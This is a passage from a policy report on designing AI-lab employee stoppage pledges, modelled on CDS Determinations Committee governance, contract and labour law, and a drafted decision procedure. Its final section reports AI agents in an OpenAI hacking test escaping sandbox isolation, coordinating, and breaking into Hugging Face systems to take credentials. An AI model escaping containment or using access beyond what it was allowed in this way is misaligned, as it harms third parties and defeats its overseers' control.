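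Linklaters chose three independent members because together they could block a finding, but whether they could depends on the size of the committee. If three independents joined today's 11 voting firms, a finding would need 12 of 14 votes to meet the 80% threshold, so the firms could not reach it alone. But Linklaters also suggested having eight dealers and four non-dealers. With three independents, that makes 15 votes, and the 12 firms could reach 80% by themselves. A drafter who wants outsiders to have a veto should write it into the rules.

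Linklaters also proposed letting a DC vote by simple majority to send a difficult question to a panel of independent lawyers. Unlike external reviewers, this panel could take over before anyone voted on the answer, and it would hear no advocates. It would decide from the DC's materials and a published briefing on the arguments, and its answer would bind the market. One person worried that DCs would use the panel to avoid hard questions. Linklaters saw no harm in that if the panel answered them well, and thought that sending the panel all the controversial cases would largely remove the concern about conflicts of interest.

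The regulators preferred to send almost every question about credit events to independent deciders. Linklaters wanted to give the independent panel a smaller role at first and expand that role if the panel worked. It also recommended allowing firms with conflicts of interest to withdraw from a case, and adopting a stricter code of conduct. Under that code, the people deciding a firm's vote could not know the firm's net position or discuss the merits of the case with its traders.

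The committees have not adopted these changes. In *Strengthening DC Governance* (2025), ISDA said it would work on detailed proposals for independent members, and in June ISDA (2026) described the move towards deciders who do not trade CDS as already agreed. But according to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Appointment of S&P Global Market Intelligence* (2026), the new administrator's appointment did not include approval of any structural change. Each change still needs public consultation and a supermajority vote of the Governance Committee.

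### Pledge deciders with something to gain or lose

A pledge committee made up of lab employees would have conflicts of its own, and some of them have nothing to do with money.

| The decider | Likely error | Disclosure | Recusal (stepping aside) | Outside members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns shares in the lab | Missed trigger | Shows how much she could lose | Could remove nearly everyone who works there | Solve this if they hold no AI shares |
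| Works for a rival | False trigger if only the accused lab's staff stop work | Simple, since her employer is easy to check | Works if other labs and outsiders can fill the seats | Solve this unless the rival pays them |
| Fears dismissal | Missed trigger | Makes it worse if her name becomes public | Removes the people who know the lab best | Help, though they may want work from labs later |
| Wants a stoppage for its own sake | False trigger | Reveals public statements but not private hopes | Could remove many of the pledgers | May want a stoppage too |

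The pledge's terms can change which way a decider leans. If only staff at the accused lab have to stop work, a decider employed by a rival benefits from finding that the trigger has occurred, because her own lab gets ahead. But if pledgers at every lab have to stop, the same finding may cost her several months' pay. Drafters who choose the second version should worry less about rivals plotting against each other and more about a whole committee that would prefer not to act.

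A pledge also can't copy the separation between a bank's lawyers and its traders. A bank can keep its lawyer from learning its net position, but an engineer will know that she owns $2 million of her employer's shares. The argument about future cases is also weaker, because a pledge committee might decide only one real case, whereas a bank that reads the rules selfishly this year may find itself on the other side next year.

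Disclosure still helps, because pledgers can judge a decision better if they know who stood to lose from it. Members could tell the pledge's secretary about their shares, employer, job applications and public statements about the case, and the secretary could publish a summary without names. But pledgers would have to trust the secretary, and a lab might identify a member from the summary of her shareholdings. An employee who would be in danger if the lab learned her name should help the committee as a witness and let someone safer vote.

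Recusal works only when few members share the conflict. If every member with shares in an AI company stepped aside, a committee of lab employees might have nobody left. Recusal also changes how many members it takes to block a finding. Suppose an 11-member committee uses the 80% rule. Three members can normally block a finding, but if four members withdraw, two of the remaining seven can do so. A substitute should therefore replace each member who withdraws. The substitutes should come from outside the labs, or they will probably have the same conflicts.

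The hardest conflict of interest to handle is a member's wish for a stoppage. Most people who sign will already worry about AI, just as most members of a hospital's safety committee worry about patients, and that alone should not disqualify them. A better test is whether they have taken a public position on the case. A member who has posted that the lab skipped its bioweapon test should not vote on whether it did, but one who has only written that AI development is too fast could stay, provided the trigger is specific enough that her general views have little room to affect her vote.

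Adding outside members would do the most to reduce conflicts over shares and jobs, but they need to be paid and can lose their independence over time. Linklaters reviewed the DCs for ISDA in 2024, argued for six DC members in the Ardagh review in 2025, and now serves as counsel to the DCs. Law firms often take on related work, and nothing suggests that Linklaters acted improperly, but someone judging its independence would reach a different answer in each year. A pledge should set a fixed fee for outside members whatever they decide, require them to renew their disclosures for every case, and bar them from working for the labs for a year afterwards.

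Referral by simple majority would also suit a pledge. Suppose four of seven committee members suspect that the trigger has occurred, but two of them are afraid to vote against their employer. All four could still vote to refer the question to the outside panel, because that vote wouldn't commit them to an answer. The panel would need a short deadline, because members who wanted to delay a stoppage could also vote for referral.

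### Hovnanian: a company paid to default

Even a committee with no conflicts of interest might have had to rule that a credit event had occurred at Hovnanian, an American housebuilder that needed to refinance its debts in 2017. Earlier loan terms stopped it from using its cash to redeem most of the notes due in 2019, so it had to borrow. At first it had little success finding lenders.

The investment firm Solus thought Hovnanian was safer than other investors believed. By the end of 2017 it had sold $260.5 million of credit default swap (CDS) protection on the company, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Solus Alternative Asset Management LP v. GSO Capital Partners L.P.* (2018). GSO, a lender to troubled companies, had bought a large amount of protection and offered Hovnanian a deal that would trigger a payout.

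GSO would lend at rates that other lenders would not match. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Unconventional CDS Credit Events* (2018) lists a $132.5 million loan at 5%, up to $80 million more on request, and a $125 million credit line. In return, a Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's 8% notes, and Hovnanian would deliberately miss the interest payment due to that subsidiary on 1 May 2018 while paying every other noteholder.

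Half a year's interest on $26 million at 8% is $1.04 million, just above the $1 million at which a missed payment becomes a credit event. The missed payment was too small to put Hovnanian in default on its other debts, and the only unpaid creditor was its own subsidiary, so the default would cost Hovnanian almost nothing.

The deal also increased the payout. Hovnanian issued new notes that paid only 5% and matured in 2040, so they traded at about 32% of face value in March 2018, while the next cheapest debt traded at about 82%. Since the cheapest debt usually sets the auction price, Solus might have owed about $176 million instead of $47 million at those prices. GSO had counted on its CDS profits when it set the cheap loan terms, so sellers like Solus would in effect have subsidised Hovnanian's refinancing.

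Solus had also offered Hovnanian below-market financing, on terms that would have penalised the company for causing a credit event. Hovnanian preferred GSO's terms. On 11 January 2018 Solus sued Hovnanian and GSO for market manipulation and asked the court to stop the deal.

Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused an injunction on 29 January, the day the note exchange was due to close. She reasoned that money could compensate Solus if it later won, and that CDS traders could change their own definitions through ISDA. She did not decide whether the deal was lawful. Parker reported in *Blackstone, Solus settle Hovnanian credit default swap dispute* that Solus and GSO settled in May and Solus withdrew its lawsuit. As part of the settlement, the parties waived Hovnanian's promise to miss the payment, and no credit event occurred.

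### Adding a link to worsening credit

ISDA responded in 2019 with an amendment that took effect for CDS on companies on 27 January 2020. Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020) explains that a missed payment now counts only if it results from, or results in, a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness. Guidance for the DCs lists signs that this link may be missing, such as that the company missed payments only to its own affiliates, or that its other lenders did not generally demand early repayment. Another change makes it harder to inflate payouts by issuing a bond at a steep discount. More than 1,300 parties applied the amendment to their existing contracts.

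Hovnanian's planned default would probably fail the new test, since the company could afford the payment and owed it to its own subsidiary. But GSO could have argued that the default resulted indirectly from Hovnanian's weak credit, because a stronger company would not have needed such a deal. Under the old definition, a committee mainly had to check whether the company had missed a large enough payment. Now it may also have to decide why the company missed it and what followed.

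Robert Pickel, a former chief executive of ISDA who testified for Solus, had raised this objection before the amendment existed. He said that the market needed a bright-line rule, and that a ban on engineered defaults would force the DCs to investigate a company's intentions. The amendment partly avoids his objection because it has the DCs judge causes and effects, which leave more public evidence than motives do. Most defaults remain easy to judge, because a company that has run out of money plainly has worse credit. The extra judgement matters mainly in unusual cases, where a member with a trading position has the most room to favour that position.

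The amendment does not address deals that prevent a credit event. Quinn Emanuel's *ISDA's Proposed Rules Aimed At Manufactured Defaults* (2019) describes how protection sellers helped finance the electronics chain RadioShack until many of their contracts expired in December 2014. The newspaper publisher McClatchy agreed with another seller that a subsidiary would borrow the money to repay the parent company's debts. The CDS covered only the parent, so buyers would have been paying for protection on a company with almost no debt left to default on. Quinn Emanuel had represented an investor that sold protection and opposed the Hovnanian deal, but here it criticizes sellers.

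### A test on the wrong version

A lab would rarely have a reason to trigger a pledge against itself, since nobody would pay it to do so, but it would have good reason to avoid triggering one. Suppose pledgers promise to stop work if their lab releases a major model without two weeks of bioweapon testing. The lab tests an early version for 14 days, trains it for six more weeks, partly on biology research, and releases it under the same name. It publishes the correct test dates. On a literal reading of the pledge, the lab has tested the model, although nobody knows what the released version can do.

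The drafter could require two weeks of testing on the exact version that the lab releases. That bright-line rule would catch this lab, but it would also catch a lab that corrected a spelling mistake in the model's welcome message the night before launch. An engineer who wanted a stoppage could even make such a change herself, and several hundred people would then have to stop work.

A condition like the one in the 2019 amendment would prevent this. The pledge could count an untested change only if it might reasonably be expected to make the model more useful for building bioweapons. Further training on biology research or weaker safeguards would probably count, but a change to the welcome message probably would not. The drafter could keep the exact-version rule as the default and excuse a change only if the experts found it harmless, so that a lab could not benefit from leaving the experts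 uncertain.

The experts would then have to judge changes that fall between these examples, such as extra training on general chemistry. An engineer with shares in the lab might honestly persuade herself that the training was harmless, while a colleague who had hoped for a stoppage might decide it was harmful. The drafter should have outside experts with no stake in the lab judge such changes, and let the employees on the committee check the dates.

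## Turning a finding into action: what a pledge lacks that a contract has

Once the outside experts have judged the lab's late changes and the committee has checked the dates, the committee can announce that the trigger event has occurred. A similar announcement about a credit event leads to payment even if the losing side disagrees, but after a finding under a pledge, several hundred people still have to decide whether to go to work.

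### How a credit event becomes a payment

A Determinations Committee (DC) has power over traders because they gave it that power in their contracts. ISDA's *Charter for the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee* (2026) describes the DCs as set up under "contractual arrangements". An early version of the rules, ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2009), covered only trades whose terms incorporated the new system or were treated as incorporating it.

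The pension fund was owed $7 million on its airline protection. If the contract went through a clearing house, the bank that sold the protection has already deposited collateral there. The clearing house takes the $7 million from the bank's account and pays the fund, and it doesn't need the bank's cooperation even if the bank's traders think the committee was wrong. Without a clearing house, the fund can sue the bank for a definite sum.

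A merger ruling can take effect even more simply. Once the court had ruled for Fresenius, it only had to refrain from buying Akorn.

A pledger will act on a finding if she believes it, takes her promise seriously and expects the others to act too. A rumour can easily weaken that expectation. Suppose that 100 of 300 pledgers will stop work whatever happens, another 100 will stop only if they expect at least 150 people to do so, and the last 100 only if they expect at least 250. If everyone expects a full turnout, all 300 stop. If a rumour leads everyone to expect 200, the last group stays at work and the rumour comes true. If the rumoured number is 140, only the first 100 stop.

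Researchers sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* takes inspiration from synthetic biologists who voluntarily agreed to halt work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules. But those biologists were giving up research they had started themselves, while most pledgers would be defying an employer.

### Whether the pledgers have a contract

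American contract law generally requires an exchange, which can be one promise for another. Pledgers could argue that each agreed to stop work in return for the others' promises. The wording in the May 2026 proposal makes this harder to argue. A signer declares that if enough others sign, "I will agree to walk away", which a judge could read as a plan to make an agreement later. The text also doesn't say who she is making the promise to.

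The right to revoke is another weakness. If a pledger can withdraw at any time, even when the action falls due, a court may call her promise illusory and hold that she gave the others nothing. A 30-day notice period would help, because it would bind her for at least that long. Even without an exchange, a court can sometimes enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A pledger who lost her job after walking out alone might make that argument.

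The terms must also be certain enough for a court to tell whether someone broke them and what the remedy should be. A vague trigger may still be certain enough, since Delaware judges enforce merger agreements that hardly define a material adverse effect. Naming someone to decide whether the trigger has occurred makes it more certain. The promised action may be a bigger problem. If an engineer has pledged to stop capabilities work, it isn't obvious whether she breaks the pledge by speeding up software that her lab uses for both safety tests and training runs.

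A pledge at a California lab faces a further difficulty because a state statute voids contracts that restrain anyone from practising a lawful profession. Courts mostly apply the statute to employers that try to stop former staff from joining competitors, but a promise to build no models for three months is also a restraint. A court would also refuse to enforce a pledge between employees of rival labs if it broke antitrust law. No American court is known to have ruled on either question for a pledge like this.

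The closest precedents come from unions. In *NLRB v. Allis-Chalmers* (1967), the US Supreme Court allowed a union to fine members $20 to $100 for crossing its picket line, and to sue a member who didn't pay. But in *Pattern Makers' League v. NLRB* (1985), the Court upheld a ruling that a union couldn't fine members who had resigned from it before going back to work. Workers can therefore bind each other to a strike only while they remain union members, and they can resign even during the strike.

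A drafter who doesn't want colleagues suing each other can state that the pledge is not legally binding, and courts will usually respect that. The statement might also attract people who would be afraid to sign a contract.

### What a court could order

Even if the pledge is a contract, a judge is unlikely to order anyone to keep it. American courts don't order people to perform personal services, partly because forced work resembles servitude and partly because a judge can't easily check whether the work is being done properly.

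Courts do sometimes order people not to work. In the English case *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the singer Johanna Wagner had promised to perform only at one London theatre and then agreed to sing at a rival. The court would not make her sing at the first theatre but stopped her from singing at the second. A pledger who asks a judge to keep her colleague off a training run could cite this case, since she is also asking the court to stop someone from working.

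But Lumley had hired Wagner and stood to lose his audience to a competitor. The pledger has no business to protect, and she would be asking the judge to take away a colleague's salary. American courts are reluctant to grant an order that would leave someone without a reasonable way to make a living. The judge would also have to check what the colleague was working on each day. The promised three months might be over before the court heard the case.

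Damages would be hard to prove. If an engineer who earns $30,000 a month stops work for three months while a colleague who also signed keeps working, she loses $90,000, but she would have lost the same amount if he had kept his promise. If the lab dismisses her because only 40 people walked out, she could argue that it would never have dismissed 300, but she would still have to prove that she would have kept her job if this one colleague had joined. The public might suffer the greatest harm if the stoppage fails, but a court probably wouldn't let members of the public sue over a promise that employees made to each other.

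The pledge could set a sum in advance, such as $5,000, that anyone who keeps working would owe. Courts enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure, but not if it is a penalty meant to frighten people into keeping their promise. A sum large enough to influence a well-paid researcher would look more like a penalty.

### When the law protects a walkout

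If a lab punishes pledgers for stopping work, labour law may matter more to them than contract law. The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities" for employees' "mutual aid or protection". Fortune's *Alphabet AI workers illegally silenced pay complaint alleges* (2025) notes that this protection extends to the vast majority of employees, who have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven machinists walked out of a freezing workshop after the furnace broke down. The Supreme Court held that the company could not fire them for leaving, even though they had no union and had made no formal demand.

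Even protected strikers can lose their jobs, because employers have been allowed since a 1938 Supreme Court ruling to hire permanent replacements during an ordinary strike. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes this as firing strikers after the strike, but replaced strikers still have a right to be recalled when suitable jobs open up. Workers who strike because their employer broke labour law, for instance by firing an organiser, can normally get their jobs back at once.

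Supervisors have no such protection. The Act defines them as people who use independent judgement to exercise powers such as hiring, disciplining, assigning or responsibly directing others on the employer's behalf. Job titles don't settle the matter, so a "research lead" who only gives technical advice may still be protected, while one who assigns people to projects may not be. The courts also exclude managers who set company policy. A pledge that counts only a dozen top researchers, because the lab would struggle to replace them, may depend on the people with the weakest legal protection.

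The Act's protection also depends on the purpose of the protest. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that the Act did not protect nurses who had reported excessive heat in a New York nursing home to a state hotline. The heat affected the nurses' own working conditions, but they had complained on behalf of the residents. Pledgers who stop work because an untested model might help someone build a bioweapon are similarly acting for the public.

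The Astral Codex Ten essay suggests linking AI safety to working conditions through safety team staffing, whistleblower protection, or the risk that AI will automate the researchers' own jobs. It concedes that "AI might destroy the world" would probably not count as a workplace complaint. A drafter could therefore have pledgers demand enough staff to run the promised tests and protection for anyone who reports a skipped test. Those demands need to be sincere, because a lab would quote the pledge's statement of purpose against its signers if the workplace demands appeared only in a footnote.

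A pledge across several labs is even harder to defend. If OpenAI releases an untested model and an Anthropic engineer stops work in response, she has no complaint about her own employer. The law often protects strikes in support of other workers, but that protection depends on what those workers' dispute is about.

In 1980 an American dockers' union refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that federal courts could not issue an injunction to stop the boycott in Jacksonville, even though its motive was political. But in another case that year it held that the union's boycott was illegal because it harmed companies that had no dispute with the dockers. The ban the union broke applies to labour organisations, and it is unclear whether a loose group of pledgers would count as one.

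The Board also changes how it interprets the law. Greg Volynsky, a Harvard law student, reported in 2023 that it had broadened its reading of "concerted activities". By 2026 the Board's general counsel was asking it to reverse several decisions from that period. The National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for September 2026* (2026) describes a ruling of 23 September that lets an employer discipline an employee for misconduct during a protected protest if the employer can show that it would have imposed the same discipline without the protest.

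A lab could use that ruling against a pledger who shares an internal document during a walkout. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers say this was a pretext for punishing them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. They were not on strike, but a dismissed pledger could expect the same dispute over the lab's real reason for the firing.

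### Coming to work and refusing part of it

The May proposal lets pledgers choose "showing up but refusing to work on anything but AI safety projects". This option has the weakest legal protection, though it seems the gentlest because the lab keeps its staff and the staff keep their salaries. US law generally lets employees work or strike, but doesn't protect them if they collect their pay while choosing which of their assigned tasks to do. In 1946, a federal appeals court held that the retailer Montgomery Ward could fire employees who refused to process orders from a branch where colleagues were on strike.

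The same reasoning would apply to an engineer who tells her manager that she will do only safety work for the next three months. If he tells her to fix a training run and she refuses, the lab can probably dismiss her, even if the pledge is about safety staffing and would have protected her in a full walkout.

| What the pledger does | If the protest concerns working conditions | If it concerns only the danger of the model |
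|---|---|---|
| Walks out completely | The lab may not fire her for striking but may permanently replace her | The lab may fire her |
| Comes in and refuses capabilities work | The lab may usually fire her | The lab may fire her |
| Transfers to safety work or takes leave with permission | She needs no strike protection while she has permission | The same |

The table applies to employees who are not supervisors. A pledge could keep the safety-work option by requiring each pledger to ask for a transfer first. If the lab refuses, she walks out and offers to come back for safety work. The lab then decides whether it wants her on those terms, and meanwhile she isn't paid for work she refuses to do.

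Smaller protests have the same weakness. Refusing to work on one delivery to the government is milder than a walkout, but it gives the lab stronger legal grounds to dismiss the employee. A single refusal of overtime may be protected, but repeated refusals usually are not.

British law differs on this point, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London. If a union there wins a valid ballot and gives proper notice, its members can refuse particular tasks and still have protection against dismissal, though the employer may withhold their pay. But the dispute must be mainly about matters like employment terms or working conditions.

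The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that all this matters less than it seems, because the researchers are scarce and firing dozens of them would be a public relations disaster. That is plausible for a large walkout, but it offers little comfort to the first ten people who walk out, or to a junior engineer whose work a colleague could take over. Visa holders also risk their immigration status. Under federal rules, joining a strike does not by itself end an H-1B worker's legal status, but losing her job starts the 60-day limit for finding another sponsor.

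### Names, deposits and strike pay

A court is unlikely to enforce the pledge, so its organisers might look for other ways to make people keep their word. The May proposal would publish all the names once its condition is met, and there is good evidence that publicity can change behaviour when the action is easy. Before a 2006 election in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter showing whether they and their neighbours had voted in the past, and promising an updated version after the election. Turnout was 37.8% in those households and 29.7% in households that received no letter.

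Voting takes an hour and nobody loses their job for doing it, so similar pressure could have a much smaller effect on a three-month stoppage. The Michigan letters also concerned what people had done, while a list of signatures only shows who made a promise. To put similar pressure on pledgers, the organisers would have to publish who had stopped work.

Either list would help a lab that wanted to retaliate. The three researchers OpenAI fired warned that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to KJZZ. Publishing every name at once gives people some safety in numbers, but only if most of them act. The organisers could ask pledgers to confirm privately over the weekend that they will stop, and publish the names only if enough do.

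Money deposited in advance would serve the same purpose as the bank's collateral at the clearing house. If 300 pledgers each paid $5,000 to an independent trustee, the trustee would hold $1.5 million. The trustee would return pledgers' money if they stopped work when the trigger occurred, or if the pledge expired without a trigger.

A 2015 experiment by Scott Halpern and colleagues suggests how this might go. They offered programmes for quitting smoking to employees of the pharmacy company CVS and their friends and relatives. Of those offered a reward of about $800 for quitting, 90% accepted. Only 14% accepted when they had to put down $150 of their own money, which they would get back with a $650 reward if they quit. The deposit seemed to work better for people willing to accept either offer, but the reward helped more people overall because so few would risk their own money.

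A deposit might similarly produce a short list of reliable pledgers, but $5,000 probably would not hold them to their promise. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public within a year, and someone who owns $2 million of those shares would hardly miss the deposit. A much larger sum would drive away people without savings and might count as an unenforceable penalty. If the group is legally a union, keeping the deposit of someone who resigned from it could also conflict with the *Pattern Makers* ruling.

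The trustee would also need someone to decide who had kept the promise. If a pledger stayed at work but said she only fixed a safety tool, the committee would have to make a second finding, about her conduct. It would be simpler to return the deposit to anyone who proves she was on leave, on strike or in an approved safety role for the whole period.

A strike fund pays people who act and requires less of those who sign. Paying 300 pledgers $10,000 a month for three months would cost $9 million. The monthly payment would be far more than ordinary strike pay, which was $500 a week for American car workers in 2023, but well below many AI researchers' salaries. It is hard to tell how much strike pay raises turnout, because unions with large funds usually differ in other ways from unions without them. Its most likely effect on a pledge would be to keep people who have rent to pay from dropping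 out in the second month.

Pledgers could finance the fund themselves, but few would contribute $30,000 each. Donors who want AI development to slow down could pay for it, but managers would then accuse the strikers of working for an outside campaign. Money from a rival lab would be worse, since the rival would be paying to halt a competitor's work. The fund also couldn't replace a dismissed pledger's unvested shares or give her a visa. It might do more good by paying for employment and immigration lawyers.

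### Suing the deciders

Publishing a finding could expose the deciders to lawsuits. Anyone who trades CDS on ISDA's standard terms agrees not to hold DC members liable for their decisions, even negligent ones, except in cases of fraud or wilful misconduct. The waiver doesn't stop a trader from filing a lawsuit, or a regulator from investigating, which may be why members still worry about both.

Arbitrators have similar protection. Under the rules of the German Arbitration Institute, DIS (2018), an arbitrator is liable for her decision only if she intentionally broke her duty. For other acts connected with the case, she is also liable for gross negligence. Under an older set of rules the institute administered, DIS (2012), the parties also waive claims against its staff and appointing committee, except for intentional wrongdoing.

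A pledge could copy both ideas. Pledgers would agree not to sue the committee, its secretary, its experts or the institution that appointed them over an honest mistake. Without that waiver, a pledger who lost her job after a false trigger might sue them for several years' lost income, claiming they had been careless. The waiver would not cover fraud, and some courts would also refuse to apply it to gross negligence. It would have to be binding even if the promise to stop work is not, so the drafter should put it in a separate agreement that each pledger signs.

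The lab has not agreed to any waiver, so it could sue for defamation if the committee wrongly announced that it had skipped a bioweapon test, or claim that the committee had interfered with its employees' contracts. In the United States, a well-known lab would probably have to prove that the committee knew its statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Interference would also be hard to prove in California, where most employees may leave at any time and an employer must usually show that the outsider did something unlawful apart from the interference itself. California also lets defendants ask a court to dismiss weak claims about public statements early in the case, and recover their legal costs if they succeed.

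Committee members would still need money for a defence before they recovered any costs. The organisers could set up a non-profit company to employ the deciders, publish the findings under its own name and promise to pay members' legal bills. Careful wording reduces the risk further. If the committee writes "The lab lied about its testing", it accuses someone of dishonesty, which it might not be able to prove. It could instead write "The lab's published dates show three days of testing, and clause 4 requires fourteen", which gives readers the evidence and pledgers all they need to know.

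## Drafting the procedure and testing it on a real event

A committee can cite clause 4 and a set of published dates only if the pledge already specifies who may raise the question, what counts as evidence and how many votes decide it. The procedure below, which nobody has adopted, is this report's illustration of how a pledge might do this. It is written for employees of several labs who have promised to stop capabilities work for three months after a trigger event. They have appointed a committee of eleven, with an outside administrator as its secretary, as ISDA and the Governance Committee arranged for the CDS market in June 2026.

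### From the event to the expiry date

1. The event and its date. The pledge lists each trigger event in words that an outsider can check. The committee answers a single question: "Has this event occurred, and if so, when?" Each occurrence counts separately and binds everyone whose signature was valid on that day. The list follows the CDS definitions, which name each kind of credit event. The main alternative is a general standard such as a material adverse effect, which would also cover dangers the drafter failed to imagine.

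2. Who may ask. Any pledger may submit a question through the secretary, who checks her signature and tells nobody her name. CDS traders ask most of their questions anonymously in the same way. The alternative is to let only the lab raise the question, as the published terms of the AGI clause appeared to do.

3. Acceptance. Two committee members must agree within two working days to consider the question, the same number that the CDS rules require for an anonymous one. If the lab has publicly admitted the facts, the committee has to consider it. The alternative is to accept every complete question automatically. Linklaters' review for ISDA favoured this for widely traded companies because it saves time, but in a pledge it would let one person start a public inquiry into any lab.

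4. Evidence. The asker supplies evidence for each part of the trigger on a checklist like the one Linklaters proposed. A question with a gap stays on file, and anyone may add a document that fills it. The committee uses only evidence it can publish, and two articles that draw on the same source count as one. It can consider an event of any age if the evidence became public in the past 60 days. The secretary gives the lab three working days to reply. Anyone else who wants to argue for an answer must do so briefly and through a named lawyer. Linklaters preferred to name the client too, to discourage weak arguments, but a pledger could lose her job if her name came out. The main alternative is a sealed review of internal documents, which would catch more events and put more employees at risk.

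5. Recusal. Nine members are outsiders who own no shares in AI companies, and two are employees of different labs. A member steps aside if the question concerns her employer or if she has taken a public position on it, and an outside substitute votes instead. This follows the rules for external reviewers in the CDS market. The alternative is the CDS committees' own rule, which makes almost nobody step aside and so keeps experienced people in the room along with their conflicts.

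6. Vote. Within 14 days of accepting the question, each member votes "yes", "no" or "not proven". A member should vote "yes" if she thinks the event more likely than not occurred. Nine "yes" votes make a finding that it did, which is the 80% rule of the CDS committees applied to eleven people. If nine members vote "no" or "not proven", the question closes until somebody produces new evidence. The main alternative is a simple majority of six.

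7. Review of a split. If neither side gets nine votes, or 14 days pass without a vote, three reviewers whom the pledgers named in advance decide within 12 working days. They read arguments from a lawyer for each side. Two votes are enough for a "yes" if most of the committee also voted "yes", and otherwise all three must agree. The model is external review in the CDS market, with a higher bar for overruling the committee. The alternative is the independent panel that Linklaters proposed, which could take over before any vote.

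8. Published reasons. The secretary announces the result on a Friday evening, with the number of votes for each answer and the reasons for it, including the minority's. The model is the reasoned decision that external reviewers publish. Linklaters would let the committees' reasons follow the announcement, but pledgers who must decide by Monday whether to stop work need them at once. The alternative is to publish only the result. That gives critics less to attack, but pledgers who expected a different answer are more likely to accept one that the committee has explained, and no court is likely to make them comply.

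9. Expiry. The stoppage starts on the following Monday and ends after three months, and another finding during that time does not extend it. The whole pledge lapses at the end of 2030 unless its signers renew it. The fallback date in the 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is the model. An open-ended pledge would save the organisers from collecting signatures again, but people might remain bound by wording written for models that nobody uses any more.

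A separate group maintains the definitions and takes no part in findings. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees split the work this way in July 2025.

### Six votes or nine

Suppose each of the eleven members is right 80% of the time, whatever the true answer, and they make their mistakes independently. If the event occurred, the chance of exactly k correct votes is C(11, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(11 − k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of eleven. That gives 29.5% for nine correct votes, 23.6% for ten and 8.6% for eleven. The chance of at least nine correct votes is therefore 61.7%, and the chance of at least six, calculated the same way, is 98.8%.

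The table also shows what happens after a review, assuming that each reviewer is right 80% of the time too.

| Rule | Finds an event that occurred | False trigger if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Six votes | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Nine votes, before any review | 61.7% | 0.002% |
| Nine votes, then any two of three reviewers | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| Nine votes, then the review in step 7 | 95.6% | 0.4% |

Under the nine-vote rule, almost all the remaining cases, about 38% of the total, go to review. If any two reviewers can settle them, the procedure produces more false triggers and misses more real events than a simple majority, because three people decide instead of eleven. Step 7 removes most of those false triggers by making it harder to overrule the committee, but the procedure still misses 4.4% of real events, compared with 1.2% for a simple majority. If the event was as likely as not to begin with,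 step 7 is the better choice only when a false trigger does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a missed event.

If reviewers were more accurate, each right 90% of the time, even the two-out-of-three version would slightly outperform a simple majority. Hearing both sides should help reviewers, but they also get the hardest questions.

Requiring nine votes is useful because some members may want a particular answer. If members made only honest, independent mistakes, a drafter would have little reason to require that many. Suppose three members always vote "yes" because they want a stoppage. Under a simple majority, they need only three of the other eight to be wrong, so a false trigger happens 20.3% of the time. Under the nine-vote rule, they need six to be wrong, which happens about 0.1% of the time.

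But three members who always vote "no" can block every finding that a trigger has occurred, because a finding needs nine votes and only eight remain. Under a simple majority rule, the committee would still find a real event 79.7% of the time. Under the nine-vote rule, nearly every real event would go to review, and the reviewers in step 7 would find about 82% of them. The procedure therefore puts only two lab employees on the committee, so that they cannot block a finding unless an outsider votes with them.

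No threshold protects against a mistake that everyone shares. If a lab publishes false test dates and all eleven members believe them, they will all vote "no". In the extreme case where the members are always right or wrong together, the committee is right 80% of the time whether it needs six, nine or eleven votes. Adding members would not help, but evidence from a separate source might.

### What the committee could have found in July 2026

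Suppose the pledge had been in force last summer with the trigger "a lab's AI system gains unauthorised access to a third party's systems". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The AI agents in the test were supposed to stay isolated from the internet and from each other. They escaped that isolation, worked together and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

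The public first heard about the incident on 16 July, when Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had reached some internal data and login credentials over a weekend. The company did not know which model was responsible, so a pledger who submitted a question that day would have had to leave the name of the lab blank.

On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the breach based on Hugging Face's own post. Under step 4 the two accounts count as one source, and neither named a lab. The next day OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

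OpenAI gave more details at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a video of the talk. According to Willison, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked for the revocation of the credentials its agents had taken and heard that they had already been revoked.

| Date | What was public | What the committee could find |
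|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Nothing | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by AI agents but cannot identify the model | Unauthorised access, but no lab to name, so the question stays on file |
| 20 July | Axios repeats Hugging Face's account | The same |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models did it | Yes, probably on the weekend of 11–12 July |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the models used four accounts on other services, and a few more during other tests | Yes, with possible further events |
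| 5 August | OpenAI presents a timeline at Black Hat | Yes, with firmer dates |
| 26 August | OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July and reports earlier use of other people's Hugging Face logins in May; METR and Redwood publish their own investigation | Yes for July, and arguably for May too |

OpenAI made its admission on a Tuesday. The committee would have had to consider the question at once, and any member from OpenAI would have stepped aside for a substitute. OpenAI would have had until Friday 24 July to reply. The committee could have voted that day and announced its finding in the evening, and the stoppage would have started on Monday 27 July, 16 days after the break-in began.

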